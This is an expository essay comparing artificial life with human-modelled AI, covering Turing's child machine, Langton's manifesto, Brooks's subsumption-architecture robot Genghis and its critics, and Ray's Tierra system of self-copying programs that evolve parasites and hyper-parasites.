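# Artificial life as a route to machine intelligence: evolving behaviour versus building human-like AI

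## Two aims: a human-like mind or an evolved one

Artificial life, as the philosopher Mark Bedau describes it in *Artificial life*, is a search for the general properties of living systems through making life-like behaviour in software, hardware or biochemicals. The field held its first workshop at Los Alamos in 1987. It overlaps with artificial intelligence (AI) because living things sense, learn and choose, so anyone who builds a life-like agent has to build some of those abilities too. But most AI research has taken the human mind as its model or human performance as its standard, and artificial life mostly has not. Since the 1980s, researchers have built a handful of systems that evolve behaviour instead. The results often surprised them, which raises the question of how far anyone can understand or supervise something that evolved.

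In *Narratives of Artificial Life*, a 1999 book chapter, the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles wrote that in AI "the human was the measure", and the machine was an attempt to reproduce the human in another medium. Artificial life aimed instead to have intelligence evolve inside the machine, along pathways that the "creatures" (the evolving programs) find for themselves. Hayles also saw researchers in artificial life reversing AI's approach. They began to take the machine as a model for the human, and to treat consciousness as a late by-product of many simple processes running underneath it.

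"Find" is a figure of speech here. The programs aren't looking for anything, but some leave more copies than others. Much of Hayles's chapter is about how similar words, such as "creature" and "ancestor", bring ideas of purpose into descriptions of running code.

### The human as the measure

Hayles's example of the AI side is the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a parlour game, the imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's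 part, so the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being, which is the version most people now know. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questioning.

One of Turing's sample exchanges shows what it means to measure a machine against a human. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the player answers 105621, when the correct sum is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, a slow wrong answer helps a player pass as human more than an instant correct one, since he also remarked that slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would immediately give away a man pretending to be a machine.

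Turing recognised that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and that such a machine could fail his test. He called this objection "a very strong one" but set it aside, arguing that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the imitation game well. That reply is fair, but it means that although passing is some evidence of intelligence, a machine that fails may be either unintelligent or just unlike us. Researchers in artificial life are largely interested in machines that would fail the test.

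The same paper also proposes a route to human-like intelligence that resembles evolution. Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the whole program by hand if they never threw anything away. As a quicker method, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly with signals for reward and punishment. Since nobody would get the child right the first time, an experimenter would build one, try to teach it, then build another and see whether it learned better or worse. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change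 to fix it, rather than waiting for a random mutation.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to some extent to predict what the pupil will do. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. This isn't possible with a learning machine, and Turing seems to have accepted the loss without much regret. Early in the paper he had said that he wanted to admit machines whose makers could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, because they had used a largely experimental method. He taught one child machine a few things himself, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

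Turing's test fits Hayles's account of AI, but his child machine only half fits, because he proposed to reach a human mind through trial, variation and selection.

### Life as it could be

Christopher Langton, who organised the 1987 workshop, wrote the founding statement of artificial life as the introduction to its proceedings. About a decade later, he reprinted its opening in *A New Definition of Artificial Life* and noted that people had come to call it a manifesto. In it, Langton defined artificial life as the study of man-made systems whose behaviour is characteristic of natural living systems. He argued that because all known life descends from common ancestors and runs on carbon chemistry, biologists have in effect a single example, and cannot easily tell which of its features are essential to life and which are accidents of history on Earth. Alien organisms are unlikely to turn up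 soon, so the remaining option is to make other forms of life and compare them, which would place "life-as-we-know-it" within the larger picture of "life-as-it-could-be".

Langton's method runs from the bottom up. A biologist traditionally starts with the whole organism and works down through organs, tissues and cells to molecules. Langton proposed to start with a large number of simple rule-following parts, let them interact, and see what the whole does. No central controller directs the parts. He called the behaviour of the whole *emergent*, meaning that it comes out of the local interactions and that nobody wrote it into any one part. (He also hoped that some of these systems would be alive and not only models of life, a claim that soon became controversial.)

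*Artificial Life*, a revised version of Langton's essay with references as late as December 1992, applies the same reasoning to AI. Langton wrote that both fields aim to build generators of behaviour. AI first looked to natural intelligence for the mechanism, but nobody knew what it was, and after "an initial flirt with neural nets" the field settled on the other available source of complex behaviour, serial computer programs. Its methods therefore had no demonstrable relation to the way intelligence arises in nature. He also argued that AI had concentrated on intelligent solutions when it should have focused on intelligent behaviour.

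A chess program, for example, has done its job when it prints a good move, and how it got there is of secondary interest. A foraging ant never arrives at an answer but keeps acting as its surroundings change. Langton wanted to study this continuing activity, or in his terms, the ongoing dynamic rather than the state in which it ends.

Langton's description of the AI of his day was reasonable, but his argument for artificial life as a route to intelligence has a gap. He claimed an advantage for artificial life because many of the mechanisms behind the behaviour of living systems are known, yet he also said that the mechanisms of natural intelligence are still unknown. The advantage carries over only if intelligence will emerge from the mechanisms of life once someone has them running in a computer. That may be true, since it happened at least once on Earth, but in the early 1990s it was an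 unproven assumption.

### Dyer's comparison

Michael Dyer, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, shared the bet. *Toward Synthesizing Artificial Neural Networks that Exhibit Cooperative Intelligent Behavior* (Dyer, 1994) lists eight points on which the two fields differ.

| | Artificial intelligence | Artificial life |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of study | The individual | A group or population |
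| What cognition is | Operations of logic | The working of a nervous system |
| Link to the senses | Cognition stands apart from perception | Cognition is bound up with sensing and moving |
| Starting level | Human | Animal |
| Direction of work | Mainly top-down: engineers build complex systems | Mainly bottom-up: evolution, development and learning do the building |
| How the design gets in | Researchers specify the architecture directly | Researchers specify a genotype, and a mapping turns it into an agent |
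| Main task | Human-level mental tasks | Survival in a complex environment |
| Time span | Up to hours | Lifetimes and generations |

The typical tasks differ accordingly. Dyer named medical diagnosis, story comprehension, chess and IQ tests for AI, and avoiding predators, finding food and mates, and building nests for artificial life. He did not think the animal tasks were easy. When a honeybee colony splits, scouts search up to ten kilometres for a new home, and each dances to report the place she has found. A scout who meets a more energetic dance flies off to inspect that site, and changes her own dance only if the inspection confirms the report. Over several days the scouts come to agree, and about 30,000 bees move, though no single bee has compared all the sites. An AI researcher of the period would have tended to write a program that compares nest sites, whereas Dyer wanted to know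 what kind of nervous system, in what kind of population, would produce this behaviour.

The table exaggerates in places, as Dyer knew. He pointed out that AI had growing branches concerned with groups of programs, agents acting in an environment, and neural networks. His left-hand column describes what the field mainly emphasized at the time.

### One generation by hand

The table's fifth row gives evolution a large role. Researchers usually implement evolution on a computer with an *evolutionary algorithm*, which copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps those that do better, over many generations. They write a *fitness function* that scores the candidates to determine which get copied. A toy example can be worked through on paper.

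In a simple example, each candidate is a string of eight bits, and its score is the number of ones in it. The best possible string is 11111111, but the procedure doesn't use this fact. It starts with four arbitrary strings, keeps the best two, and makes two copies of each.

| Parent | Ones | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| 11010110 | 5 | 2 |
| 00110101 | 4 | 2 |
| 10010010 | 3 | 0 |
| 01001000 | 2 | 0 |

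That is selection and copying. For variation, flip one bit in each copy, at a position chosen by chance. Suppose the draws come out like this:

| Copy of | Bit that flips | Child | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11010110 | third, 0 to 1 | 11110110 | 6 |
| 11010110 | first, 1 to 0 | 01010110 | 4 |
| 00110101 | fifth, 0 to 1 | 00111101 | 5 |
| 00110101 | eighth, 1 to 0 | 00110100 | 3 |

The average score has risen from 3.5 to 4.5 entirely because of selection, since four exact copies of the parents would also have averaged 4.5. The flips improved two children and harmed two, leaving the average unchanged, but they also produced a string with six ones, which is better than any of the parents. That string and the one with five ones become the parents in the next round. Improvements become less likely as the number of ones rises. In a string with seven ones, a random flip helps one time in eight and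 does damage the other seven, so many versions of the procedure carry the best string over unchanged.

In Dyer's account of evolution, a second source of variation is recombination, in which two parents each contribute a part. If the two surviving parents are cut after the second bit and their tails are swapped, the children are 11110101, with six ones, and 00010110, with three. Again, one child is better than both parents and the other is worse than either.

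In serious work the bit string is a genotype, a coded description, and a mapping turns it into something that acts. Dyer's usual case is an artificial neural network (a web of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells) that controls a simulated animal. The score then depends on how well the animal does in the simulation. This makes the method useful, because a researcher can score how much food an animal finds without knowing what network would find it. The difficulty is the number of possible genotypes. The toy problem has only 256 possible strings, few enough to check by hand, but with genotypes of 1,000 bits, Dyer's example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. He listed how to cut down the search among the field's open problems.

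### When nobody writes a score

An evolutionary algorithm is closer to pigeon breeding than to natural selection because a person decides what counts as good. In Turing's scheme, that person judges the results directly. In nature, organisms that leave more descendants become more common without anyone judging them, and "fitness" describes that success after the fact.

A computer can run on the same principle if the candidates copy themselves. Suppose two programs do nothing but copy themselves. One is 100 instructions long and needs 100 steps to make a copy, while the other is 50 long and needs 50. If the computer starts with one of each and gives every program in memory the same share of processor time, then after 100 steps for each program there are two long programs and four short ones. After 200 there are four and sixteen, and after 300 there are eight and sixty-four, so the short kind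 makes up 89 per cent of the population. Memory is finite, so the computer must eventually delete old programs to make room for new ones. If it deletes them at random, the long kind will soon vanish, even though no code scores programs on their length. If copying errors also keep producing new variants, the result is natural selection, in which programs that copy themselves faster or survive longer become more common without an explicit score.

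Even without a written score, the designer still chooses the size of the memory, how the programs share the processor, and the rule for removing them. In Tierra, a well-known system of this kind by the biologist Thomas Ray, Hayles describes a "reaper" that removes the oldest programs and those that make the most errors. Such a rule favours some programs over others, even if nobody calls it a score. Dyer made the general point that researchers need only set up an environment from which some evolutionary path leads to the behaviour they want, and then asked which environments those would be. A researcher who writes a score specifies the goal but may be surprised by how a program reaches it. If the researcher specifies only the environment, what the programs come to do in it is open as well.

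### Three questions inside one contrast

The choice between a human-like mind and an evolved one combines three separate questions: whether the goal is human-like, whether somebody designed the mechanism or a search found it, and whether people can understand the result. The answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others, and much confusion comes from assuming that it does.

According to Hayles, both Ray and the roboticist Rodney Brooks believed that artificial life techniques would eventually evolve the equivalent of human intelligence inside a computer. Dyer named insight into the evolution of human intelligence as a very long-term aim of the field. Human intelligence remained a goal for these researchers, but they declined to start from it or to judge every step by how human-like it was.

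The goal also does not determine how the mechanism comes about. Turing's child machine is meant to lead to a human-like mind, but its maker arrives at it by search. Brooks's robots were first meant to match an insect's abilities, yet people wired and programmed them by hand. A 1980s diagnostic program, with rules that engineers took from doctors' practice, is both human-like and designed, and it is probably the sort of thing most critics of AI had in mind.

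Whether a program is easy to understand is a separate matter from whether a person wrote it or a search found it. The evolved string 11110110 is easy to understand. Turing, by contrast, wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one. He could read the program himself, but he defied anyone who saw only its replies to learn enough from them to predict the reply to an untried number. Langton went further and held that the only way to know what some machines will do is to run them, and a person can write a program that is unpredictable in this sense. Search does remove the guarantee that someone had some understanding of the mechanism before it worked. An engineer needs some idea of how a mechanism will work in order to design it, but a mechanism can evolve without anyone having one, so whoever wants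 to understand it has to work out afterwards how it works.

Langton, Dyer and Hayles all contrasted artificial life with the *symbolic* AI of their time, in which programs store knowledge as symbols and derive new statements from them by explicit rules. In that comparison the three answers tended to go together, since symbolic AI was human-like, designed and readable, and artificial life was none of these. They go together less well now. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of mostly human-written text, and people usually judge it by human standards, so on the question of goals it belongs with Turing's test. But nobody writes its rules. An automatic procedure gradually adjusts its internal numbers to reduce an error score, and the people who run that procedure are in much the same position as the teacher of Turing's child machine.

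## Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots

From the mid-1980s, Rodney Brooks's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built mobile robots to get around ordinary rooms. Brooks had stopped using the human mind as a model, but he still designed the robots by hand rather than evolving them. He used evolution as evidence about which parts of intelligence are hard to build, and as a metaphor for adding parts to a robot one at a time.

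### Doing without a map

Earlier mobile robots worked from a model of their surroundings. The best known is Shakey, from the late 1960s. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes the routine that Shakey and its successors shared. The robot sensed the room and built a two- or three-dimensional model of it. A planner then worked out a path using only the model, and the robot set off along it. The researchers used the most powerful computers they could get, prepared the rooms specially and kept almost everything in them still, yet the robots were extremely slow. Most of the computing went into perception and building the model. One of these robots, the Stanford Cart, failed as the sun crossed the sky because the moving shadows upset its estimate of its position.

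Hayles tells how Brooks stayed up one night watching a robot of this kind, built by his college roommate, Hans Moravec. It took several hours to cross a room, and anyone who walked in would disrupt it completely. Brooks reflected that a cockroach crosses a room in a fraction of that time, though it can't possibly have as much computing power.

His alternative was the *subsumption architecture*. Shakey's designers had divided the work by function, into seeing, modelling, planning and moving. Brooks's *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) divides it by activity, and each activity runs from the sensors to the motors, in parallel with the others. This is the best-known form of *behaviour-based AI*, which builds agents from simple links between sensing and acting, with no central model of the world. Maes's *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence* (1993) contrasts this approach with "knowledge-based"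 AI. A knowledge-based program answers a user's questions about some subject, usually one at a time, while a behaviour-based one acts directly on surroundings that keep changing and must balance several goals.

### Genghis, layer by layer

The clearest example is Genghis, a six-legged robot about 35 centimetres long and weighing about a kilogram. Brooks (1989) describes its whole design in *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*. Each leg is rigid and has two motors at the shoulder, one to swing it back and forth and one to lift it. The robot can measure its own tilt and, roughly, the load on each motor. It has two whiskers at the front and six infrared sensors that respond when something warm moves.

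The controller consists of 57 simple machines. Each holds a few numbers, some timers and a small set of states, and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Messages are at most eight bits long. Brooks added the machines in eight stages, each of which produced a working robot.

| Layer | Machines added | Input | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 12 | Stored positions | Holds every motor in place |
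| Walking | 20 | Current leg positions | Steps forward, whatever the ground is like |
| Force balancing | 12 | Load on the lifting motors | A leg that presses too hard backs off |
| Leg lifting | 6 | Load on the swinging motors | A leg that meets resistance lifts higher on its next step |
| Whiskers | 2 | Two whiskers | A front leg lifts higher before it hits an obstacle |
| Pitch stabilization | 2 | Forward and backward tilt | Stops force balancing from making overloaded legs sag |
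| Prowling | 2 | Infrared sensors | The robot walks only when something moves nearby |
| Steering | 1 | Infrared sensors | The robot turns towards the movement |

Most of the walking comes from reflexes in individual legs. Whenever a leg is up, one machine swings it forward and another puts it down. The legs also share a balancing machine, which adds up the six swing angles, counting forward as positive, and sends out small corrections until the sum is zero. Suppose all six legs start at zero and one lifts and swings forward by 20 units. The sum is 20, so the balancing machine sends every leg a series of small backward corrections. The five legs on the ground each move back by 4 units, which brings the sum to zero. Because their feet are on the floor, the body moves forward.

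The raised leg's forward-swing machine *suppresses* the backward message, which would otherwise reach that leg too. Suppression is one of the two main ways a newer machine overrides an older one, and it replaces the older machine's message with the newer one's. The other is *inhibition*, which blocks the message without replacing it. Either effect lasts only two clock ticks, or 0.08 seconds, so the newer machine has to keep sending messages to maintain it. When it stops, the older behaviour resumes, which is also why Brooks could switch off the later layers and still have a robot that walked.

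The top two layers show how Genghis follows a person without a map. Normally the prowling machine inhibits the signals that lift the legs, so the robot stands still. When the infrared sensors detect movement, the inhibition stops briefly and the robot walks. If most of the movement is on the left, the steering machine shortens the backward stroke of the left legs, so the right legs push further and the robot turns left. No machine stores where the person is. The robot steers only by which side the movement is on, which the sensors detect again at the next step. Hayles quotes Brooks's slogan for this approach, "the world is its own best model". However, once the person is out of range, Genghis has no information to guide it.

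Brooks tested the robot on a flat surface with one obstacle 5 centimetres high and recorded how much its tilt readings varied over 12 seconds. With simple walking, the standard deviation of the forward and backward tilt was 3.592. Force balancing reduced it to 2.325, and pitch stabilization to 1.921. These behaviours all ran on four small processors with about one kilobyte of working memory.

### Was the gait learned?

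Hayles says that Genghis's gait "is not programmed in advance" and that the robot has to learn to walk each time it starts, stumbling for a few seconds until the legs adjust to one another. In the 1989 paper, however, a single hand-written machine sends the lifting signals in a fixed order. One version lifts three legs together every 1.2 seconds, producing the alternating tripod gait familiar from insects. Another lifts a different leg every 0.4 seconds, from back to front. Both cycles take 2.4 seconds, and changing the gait means swapping that one machine for another. So the gait was built in, although nobody programmed the whole body's motion over rough ground.

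Hayles may have been thinking of a later experiment. In *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors*, Maes and Brooks (1990) tested a learning algorithm on Genghis, which had to learn to coordinate its legs to walk forward. Each behaviour adjusted the conditions under which it became active, to increase positive feedback and reduce negative feedback. Genghis did learn coordination in this experiment, but from feedback the researchers had chosen, much like the rewards and punishments for Turing's child machine.

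The phrase "carefully evolved" in the 1989 title, which can mislead in the same way, means that Brooks kept adding to a working network without changing what was already there. Natural evolution also builds on what exists, but Brooks chose every addition and knew what it was for. He hoped the exercise would give a hint of how to build much larger networks automatically.

Because Brooks chose every part of Genghis, the robot is fairly easy to understand from the inside. This was not a requirement of behaviour-based AI, however. Brooks wrote that it is sometimes hard to identify one event or place as the reason for such a robot's action. Maes thought it acceptable for an observer to see goals and plans in a system's behaviour that no particular internal structure accounts for. She considered it less important for a user to be able to inspect the system and find the parts responsible.

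### Three billion years to an insect

Brooks's main argument for starting with insects was based on evolutionary time. According to Hayles, he held that evolution was already 95 per cent of the way to human intelligence when insects appeared. He concluded that the hard part was producing creatures that could move around and deal robustly with their surroundings, and that the rest, including reasoning and consciousness (which he liked to call a "cheap trick"), then came relatively quickly.

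The figure is a little high on the usual dates. Life is at least 3.5 billion years old and insects appeared a little over 400 million years ago, so about 88 per cent of the time had passed by then. More seriously, life consisted of single cells for most of that time, and evolution was producing things like photosynthesis and the complex cell, not legs and eyes. Counting from the first animals, roughly 600 million years ago, insects appeared only about a third of the way to humans, which gives much less reason to think that moving and perceiving are most of the problem.

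The argument also assumes that evolution spends longest on what is hardest. Human-style reasoning may have appeared quickly because it is easy for an animal that already moves and perceives well. Or it may have been unlikely and just happened to appear soon. It seems to have evolved only once on Earth, which is some evidence that it was unlikely.

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks concluded more modestly that human intelligence had precursors, many of which other animals still have, and that studying them may show how higher thought could be organized. He also warned that evolution patches together whatever already works, so some of its results may distract engineers. This conclusion is easier to defend, but it doesn't imply that robots have to come first.

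Moravec, whose slow robot had led Brooks to this approach, expected progress in the same order. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best computer-controlled robots of the day to simple invertebrates and thought a thousand-fold increase in computer power over the next decade should make reptile-like machines possible.

### Kirsh's tea tray

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) doubted that Brooks's approach would extend from insects to people. He took Brooks to be claiming that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. Kirsh used "concept" to mean, among other things, the ability to recognize what different objects have in common and to combine that with other ideas. Someone with the concept *red* can think of red apples and red paint, even when none are in sight.

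Kirsh accepted much of Brooks's argument. In a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, whether a piece fits depends on its shape and the shape of the gap. A correct placement never spoils a later one, so a player with a trained eye can finish the puzzle without planning ahead. Kirsh thought engineers should find out how much other activity is like this.

Kirsh objected that what a creature can currently sense is often not enough to determine what it should do. His examples included predicting what other people will do, preparing for things out of sight, following a recipe or advice, working out how much paper will wrap a parcel, and most use of language. Making tea for guests combines several of these. The host has to know how many people are coming, put out enough cups and biscuits, and stack the tray so that it stays stable on the way to the parlour. Deciding what to put on the tray requires concepts,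 even if pouring and stirring may not.

Kirsh also answered the objection that reasoning is too slow for everyday life. He argued that thought can be fast, because a person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds, and some kind of concept must be involved. He conceded that nobody could settle the question without knowing how long a given creature takes to search its memory.

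Brooks responded in print to this kind of criticism by saying he had never ruled out everything his critics said he had. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes him objecting that people often read his earlier paper as advocating no representation at all. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks reported that recent robots of this type had used representations, expectations, plans, goals and learning, but not in their traditional central form.

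That narrows the disagreement. Even Genghis stores numbers that vary with the state of its legs, and Kirsh agreed that this counts as representation on a loose definition. But he wanted representations that a creature can combine freely and apply to things that are absent, and the tea tray example still requires those. Brooks rejected the compromise of putting a reasoning program on top of a layer of reflexes, which several groups were already trying. He thought the reflexes improved performance slightly and only postponed the point at which the reasoning program reached its limits.

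### Etzioni's software robots

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that this requires robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) called robotics "neither necessary nor sufficient" as a basis for AI research. An operating system or a database is also a real environment that researchers did not invent for the experiment. Working there is cheaper and avoids many motor and camera problems that Etzioni considered peripheral.

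His group built *softbots*, or software robots. One of them worked in the operating system Unix and led the group back to classical questions, such as how to plan with incomplete information. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a later version that transferred files and sent email as its equivalent of using limbs, and queried the early internet's search services as its equivalent of using senses.

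Brooks seems not to have answered Etzioni directly. His general position was that a robot's body contributes to its intelligence through its sensors and physical contact with the world, and a softbot has nothing comparable. If intelligence comes from that contact, Etzioni's softbots left out the thing to be studied along with the inconvenience of physical robots. But not everyone in behaviour-based AI thought a body was essential. Maes also applied the approach to software agents, and required only that a system be directly connected to a changing environment. Etzioni's argument succeeds under that weaker requirement.

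### From insects to Cog

Kirsh made fun of the leap from insects to people in the title of his paper. Within a few years Brooks attempted that leap with Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, a torso and arms. Hayles reports that Brooks regarded Cog as the start of his attempt at human-level intelligence.

So humans became a model again, at first for the robot's body. This follows fairly naturally from Brooks's views, since if intelligence depends on having a body, human-like intelligence probably needs a human-like body. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument from evolutionary time, which suggests building something like a reptile or a mouse first.

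The group got Cog to follow moving objects with its eyes, point at things it saw and turn a crank. These were respectable results in coordinating vision and movement, but general reasoning did not develop from them. Although this is weak evidence against Brooks, because Cog was only one project built with the hardware of its time, his own group never demonstrated the quick second step.

### Mathematics before housework

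Machines became good at reasoning before they became good at moving and perceiving, whereas Brooks's view implied that movement and perception would come first and reasoning would follow soon after. By 2026, systems trained mainly on text had reached expert level in mathematics and programming. In July 2025, for example, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, without first learning to control a body.

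Robots have improved too, though less evenly. Legged machines now run and climb stairs, so researchers have made fairly good progress on the problem Brooks took on with Genghis. Using hands in an unfamiliar place has been harder. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a wheeled robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms it had not encountered in training, and said it still often made mistakes. Its controller was a model trained first on images and text and then on robot control, roughly the reverse of Brooks's order.

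This refutes the idea that engineers must solve mobility before they can get reasoning. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks recalled that Turing had considered language learning as a field for thinking machines in the late 1940s, but worried that it depended "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion". Language models answered that doubt by learning to write from text alone. The comparison also favours Etzioni, since many programs built on language models now work through a command line, much as his Unix softbot did.

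Brooks's claim that perception and movement are hard has held up much better. A system that can prove a theorem may still be unable to carry a tea tray. But this gap may partly reflect a shortage of data. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics and code, while there are few comparable records of what hands feel and how hard they push. If that is the main reason, robots could catch up quickly once someone collects the data, and the gap would be little evidence of which ability is inherently harder.

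Genghis and the early Roomba show that a robot can behave usefully without a map, but a robot with a map can do more. In 2002 iRobot, a company Brooks had helped to found, began selling the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that covered the floor using simple reactions and no map of the room. It was cheap and it worked. In 2015 the company released a model that built a map, which let it clean in orderly rows and keep track of where it had been.

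A language model learns from text written by people with bodies and a long evolutionary history, so it may pick up the results of human reasoning without going through whatever produced it. We therefore can't tell from its success whether reasoning can arise without perception and movement in a system that has no human text to learn from. Brooks could still be right that perception and movement come before reasoning in programs that start from almost nothing and evolve.

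## Tierra: self-copying programs that evolve without a goal

Brooks chose every part of Genghis, but for Tierra Thomas Ray wrote only one short program that copied itself, and let copying errors and competition produce the rest. Ray had spent years studying rainforests, and he wanted "evolution in a bottle", a small world where he could watch an ecosystem grow from a single ancestor. Tierra's programs were *digital organisms*, which copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory and processor time. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) explains why Tierra has no fitness function, a score the researcher writes to decide which programs reproduce. Such a score can reward only what the researcher has thought of, whereas self-copying programs may come to exploit one another in ways nobody would have thought to reward.

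### A computer that tolerates mutation

Ray first planned to run his programs directly on a real computer. Langton and the physicist Doyne Farmer suggested a virtual computer instead, one that exists only as software on another machine. The most urgent reason was safety, since evolving programs could turn into viruses that keep changing and are hard to eradicate. But Ray also needed a new kind of machine code. Ordinary machine code is "brittle": almost any random change stops a program from working, so mutation produces almost no working variants to select from.

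In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray describes dealing with brittleness by keeping the language very small, at 32 instructions of five bits each. An instruction on a real processor often includes a number or an address, so it may be 32 bits long, which allows over four billion possibilities. Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program that needs the number 4 sets a counter to zero, flips its last bit to get 1, and doubles that twice.

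Ray also changed how programs jump from one piece of code to another. A normal jump gives an exact numerical address, which is easily wrong once code has moved. Tierra instead has two instructions that do nothing, 0 and 1, and programs use runs of them as labels. When a jump is followed by 0001, the system searches in both directions for the nearest 1110, the opposite pattern, and continues from there. Ray borrowed this *addressing by template* from proteins, which find each other by matching shapes. The nearest match may lie inside a different program, so one program can run another's code, which turned out to be very important.

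### Sharing memory and time

In most of Ray's runs, the programs lived in a shared memory, the "soup", with room for about 60,000 instructions. Each program can write only to its own block and to a second block it reserves for its offspring. It can read and run code anywhere, including a neighbour's code.

A circular queue called the "slicer" gives each program a small slice of processor time in turn. Ray could give every program the same size slice, which favours short programs. He could also make slices proportional to program length, which is roughly neutral, or increase them faster than length, which favours long programs.

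The reaper, which removes old and error-prone programs, is also a queue. Newborn programs join at the bottom, and once the memory is about 80 per cent full, the system removes whichever program is at the top. A program moves up one place when one of its instructions causes an error, unless the program above it has made more errors. It can move down by completing certain difficult instructions. The reaper frees a dead program's memory without erasing its code.

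Variation comes from several sources. The system flips a random bit in the soup about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes. It also flips a bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy, so an 80-instruction program makes a copying error in roughly one offspring out of 12 to 31. Instructions also occasionally execute incorrectly, so one that should add 1 may add 2 or nothing. Once parasites had evolved, their inexact copying moved pieces of code between programs, and evolution could continue even without the other sources of error.

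### The ancestor

Ray wrote the 80-instruction ancestor while debugging the system and gave it only the ability to copy itself. It begins with the label 1111 and ends with the label 1110, followed by one spacer instruction. To make a copy, it finds both labels, subtracts one address from the other to get its own length, and reserves a block of that size. It then jumps to a copying routine, labelled 1100, which copies the program one instruction at a time. Finally, a "divide" instruction gives the offspring its own processor. The first copy takes 839 processor cycles, and later ones take 813 because the program does not measure itself again.

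Ray started each run with one ancestor. After about 400,000 instructions the soup held some 375 programs and the reaper began its work.

### Parasites and their hosts

Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. Ray showed how changing a single bit could produce one. If the third symbol in the copying routine's label changes from 0 to 1, the label becomes 1110, which is also the label that marks the program's end. The program then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces an offspring of that length, which has no copying routine.

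The offspring cannot reproduce alone. But when it searches for the label 1100, the system may find that label in a neighbour, usually within a limit of 200 to 400 instructions, and run the neighbour's copying routine for the parasite. The host loses nothing directly but now shares the soup with a program that is quicker to copy. When hosts become scarce, most parasites find no copying routine within range, and the resulting errors move them up the reaper queue. Their numbers fall, the hosts recover, and the cycle repeats, much as with predators and prey in nature.

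Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite. When Ray placed one parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out. Occasionally a longer parasite, of 51 instructions, overcame this resistance. Ray tested fifteen variants of that length against one resistant host, and only one variant could persist alongside it.

He also found *hyper-parasites*, which take processor time from parasites. One differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control of the parasite's processor and replaces the location and length stored there with the hyper-parasite's own. From then on, that processor copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the ordinary parasites to extinction.

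The soup now contained mostly close relatives, and 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves only when next to a similar program. Each jumped to a label at the end of its neighbour and ran on from there into its own beginning. This helped make them 24 per cent shorter than the ancestor. Cheaters of 27 instructions then appeared between the neighbours and captured the processor as it passed. This all took about a billion executed instructions, or roughly 17 hours on the larger computers Ray used.

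Ray's terms "parasite", "social" and "cheater" suggest motives that the code doesn't have, as Hayles points out, but the relationships they describe are real enough to test. In one experiment, Ray switched off mutation and put hosts of twenty different lengths together. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the experiment with one parasite added, sixteen lengths remained, including the parasite's. Scoring programs on copying speed would not have favoured that variety.

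### Copying faster

In runs that favoured short programs, evolution also made copying faster. The shortest program that could copy itself unaided had 22 instructions and made its first copy in 146 cycles, about 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor, which took 839.

Suppose every program gets equal processor time and none dies. A population that starts with one program and doubles every *T* cycles has about 2^(*t*/*T*) members after *t* cycles. After 839 cycles there are two programs of the ancestor's kind, and 2^5.75, or about 54, of the short kind. (The formula smooths out the steps. Counting only finished copies there would be 32 at that moment, and 64 within another 40 cycles.)

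Much of this advantage depends on how the system allocates time. The short program is 80 / 22 ≈ 3.6 times shorter than the ancestor. It is also 1.6 times more efficient, using about 6.6 cycles per instruction copied instead of 10.5. If slices were proportional to length, only the factor of 1.6 would remain, so Ray's choice of slice size acted partly as a score that favoured short programs.

Evolution did not always find the shortest version. Runs that differed only in their random numbers got stuck at different lengths, including 22, 27 and 30 instructions.

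A much longer run, of fifteen billion instructions, produced a program that used *unrolling the loop*, a technique known to human programmers. The ancestor copied one instruction, checked whether it had finished, and jumped back to repeat, which took ten cycles per instruction. Its descendant copied three instructions before jumping back, which took 18 cycles, or six per instruction.

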